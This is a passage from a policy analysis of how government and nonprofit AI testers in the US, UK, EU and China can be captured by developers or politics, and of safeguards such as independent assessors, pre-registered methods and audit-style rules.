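Free use of models creates a milder dependence. AVERI, the nonprofit that tested Google's Gemini, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts model credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It took no payment for the Gemini test. The African research community Masakhane used free OpenAI credits for a benchmark on which it tested OpenAI's models, and several of the benchmark's co-authors had ties to a model provider. Credits save a small organisation a lot of money, but it may then hesitate to publish something that would lose it the next batch. An investigator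 could show that this had happened only by finding that the evaluator had softened or dropped a result.

People also move between companies and evaluators. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid, because few people outside the large developers have worked on the most advanced models, and a former employee may know exactly where to look for problems. Moves in the other direction pose a more serious risk, because a government tester may hope for a job at the company whose model they are testing. If a tester negotiated a job with a company while grading its model, and graded it more generously than colleagues did, that would be evidence of capture. Requiring staff to declare such talks and step aside would be a small burden.

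Governments also share a small group of contractors. SecureBio works with both CAISI and the EU's AI Office. Scale AI worked with SecureBio and university researchers on *LLM Novice Uplift*, which found that non-experts with AI help outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks of biosecurity tasks. The organisations that measure biological and chemical risks for governments therefore know each other's methods well.

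Sharing tests between governments probably improves them, since good virologists who can write them are scarce. But it can also lead governments to make the same mistakes. If two independently written tests each have a 10% chance of missing a certain danger, both will miss it 1% of the time. When both governments use the same test, that figure rises to 10%, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

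### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The most specific recent criticism of government control concerns the American hacking benchmark. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors.

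The criticism is mostly fair, though the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), is less clear than Liu suggests. The NSA builds the benchmark with other agencies, and the order says that the NSA's director makes "such a determination" right after a passage about setting the threshold. Read strictly, the phrase could refer only to the threshold, not to the verdict on each model. Liu takes it to cover both, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* also interprets the order as giving the director the final say on individual models. The officials the director consults have no veto.

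Suppose a fault in the scoring software counts a model's failed attacks as successes, so the model scores 72% instead of 61% and crosses the 65% threshold. If the agency that wrote the software also checks the result, it may well overlook the fault. The developer can't point out the fault without seeing the test, and its engineers may not even learn the score if they lack security clearance.

The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting weaknesses in software, so a model that finds such weaknesses would be useful to it. This could give the agency a reason to want early access to more models than safety requires. No public evidence suggests that this has influenced a decision, but the benchmark and the framework are both secret, so the public couldn't tell if it had.

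Liu proposes that the defence department choose independent assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for a sponsoring agency and are often run by universities or nonprofits. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services.

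In the example above, an assessor that ran the test with its own scorer would get 61%, and officials would have to explain the discrepancy before they designated the model. Liu concedes that this adds time and expense, but considers the expense manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. Time may be the harder problem, because the government gets a model at most 30 days before trusted partners do, and a ten-day assessment would use at least a third of that.

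These centres would be much more independent of companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the defence department, which sponsors the centres, so Liu's assessors would be checking one of their sponsor's own agencies. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies involved as an advantage, and they would help the centres get started quickly. But a centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong.

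The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also proposes a centre of the same kind, under the Commerce Department. It says that long-term partnership keeps such a centre aligned with government priorities, while independent status lets it give objective analysis. Those two aims can conflict, most obviously when the government dislikes the analysis. For the hacking benchmark, though, a Commerce sponsor would at least put the assessor outside the NSA's department.

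Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get new models early. This would help detect favouritism even if the benchmark stayed secret. If officials approved one hospital network and rejected a similar one, the second could cite the criteria and ask for an explanation.

### What each government tests and publishes

A government can mislead the public without touching a score, by choosing what to test and which results to release.

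| System | Who chooses the risks | Which models are tested | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AISI | AISI, which is part of a government department | Open models, and closed ones whose developers agree | Findings that AISI publishes |
| United States: CAISI | CAISI, within the priorities of the administration | Open models, and closed ones whose developers agree | Detailed reports on some Chinese models, much less on American ones |
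| United States: classified benchmark | The president, who limited it to hacking | Models whose developers take part | Almost nothing |
| China: filing assessment | The national standard | All generative AI services that the filing rules cover | The names of services that pass |
| European Union: AI Office | The AI Office, within the AI Act | Models it has legal grounds to examine | Possibly nothing until it takes action |

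Suppose a tester examines ten domestic and ten foreign models and finds serious faults in five of each. If it publishes only the foreign reports, readers learn about five faulty foreign models and no faulty domestic ones, even if every published sentence is accurate.

CAISI's public record looks somewhat like this, especially since it paused its reports in June. Either politics or confidentiality may explain that record. CAISI promises confidentiality to American developers in return for access to their closed models, but owes none to the Chinese developers whose open-weight models it downloads. If CAISI also published a report on an American open-weight model with similar faults, the confidentiality explanation would be much more plausible.

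Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of playing companies off against each other for favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is suing the administration, so it is not a neutral source. The government's dispute with Anthropic over military use gives the retaliation charge some support, but it doesn't show that anyone manipulated a test. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions a September agreement with Protect Democracy, but despite that agreement officials have withheld the records that might settle the matter.

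In Britain, the more likely danger is that AISI will keep quiet about problems it finds. It needs the goodwill of companies that ministers want to attract, so both AISI and ministers have reasons to avoid a public row over an unsafe model. AISI could reduce suspicion of this by publishing, each year and without naming companies, how many models it tested, how many serious problems it found and how many remained at release. The AI Office could do the same once it has enough cases that the figures wouldn't identify any company.

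China's political content rules show that a government can openly write its own interests into a test without interfering with the results. Publishing the rules makes them easier to criticise from abroad, and researchers can measure their effects, but Chinese developers still can't decline to follow them.

### How well the safeguards work

Publishing methods is the easiest safeguard. If a tester announces its scoring rule, its settings and the list of models before it sees any results, it can't easily adjust them afterwards to help a favourite. CAISI did part of this when it fixed its benchmarks in advance for one evaluation of DeepSeek. But publishing methods would not reveal the 60 replaced questions in the earlier example. To make such changes visible, the tester would have to lodge a sealed copy of the questions with someone else and record each change and the reason for it.

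Separate funding protects a tester from the influence of whoever used to pay it. Brundage has suggested pooled funding from the industry, or a rule under which developers "can pay but not select" their auditors. According to MINT Research, he cites financial auditing as a warning about auditors coming to depend on the companies they audit.

The best-known case of an auditor with a conflict of interest is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In its last full year as a client, Enron paid Andersen slightly more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. A similar rule for AI would stop a company like Scale from selling training data to developers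 whose models it tests for the government. It might also drive away the companies best able to write the tests, since selling data is probably worth far more to them than testing.

Even after the reform, companies choose and pay their auditors. Illinois has taken the same approach to AI with a new law that, from 2028, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Developers will presumably look for lenient auditors unless someone checks the auditors too.

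The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants compare a company's figures with bank statements and apply detailed rules that most of the profession accepts, but experts still disagree about which chemistry questions are dangerous. Missing money is also usually discovered eventually. If a test for a rare kind of misuse is too lenient, it may take years and a disaster before anyone finds out.

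An independent maintainer can stop a test's original owner from quietly changing it. Anthropic gave Petri to a nonprofit with this in mind. But if most of the maintainer's money comes from the original owner, it has little independence in practice. For a government test, ministers could appoint the head of the institute that runs it for a fixed term and give up the power to delay the institute's reports. This would protect the institute against political pressure, but not against pressure from companies that control its access to models.

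Competition between test owners works only if they are independent of each other. China has several state-backed testers, but all of them answer to the same government. Two Western institutes that use the same contractor aren't fully independent either. Rival governments may check each other better than friendly ones do. CAISI has good reason to look for faults in Chinese models, as a Chinese institute does in American ones. Each will probably be too harsh on the other country's models, but a buyer who reads both sets of reports will learn more than one who reads only one set.

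Rights of appeal help a developer that has received a wrong result. In the EU, a provider can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine. The American order offers nothing similar and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Executive orders usually include such a clause, which doesn't remove rights under other laws. But a developer would have difficulty using those rights to challenge a secret score, because it would first have to find out what the test had measured.

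Appeals can also make company capture worse. Developers will challenge tests that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient, so their appeals will lower the standard over time. Outside researchers would need a way to contest lenient results too, but none of the four governments currently gives them a formal right to do so.
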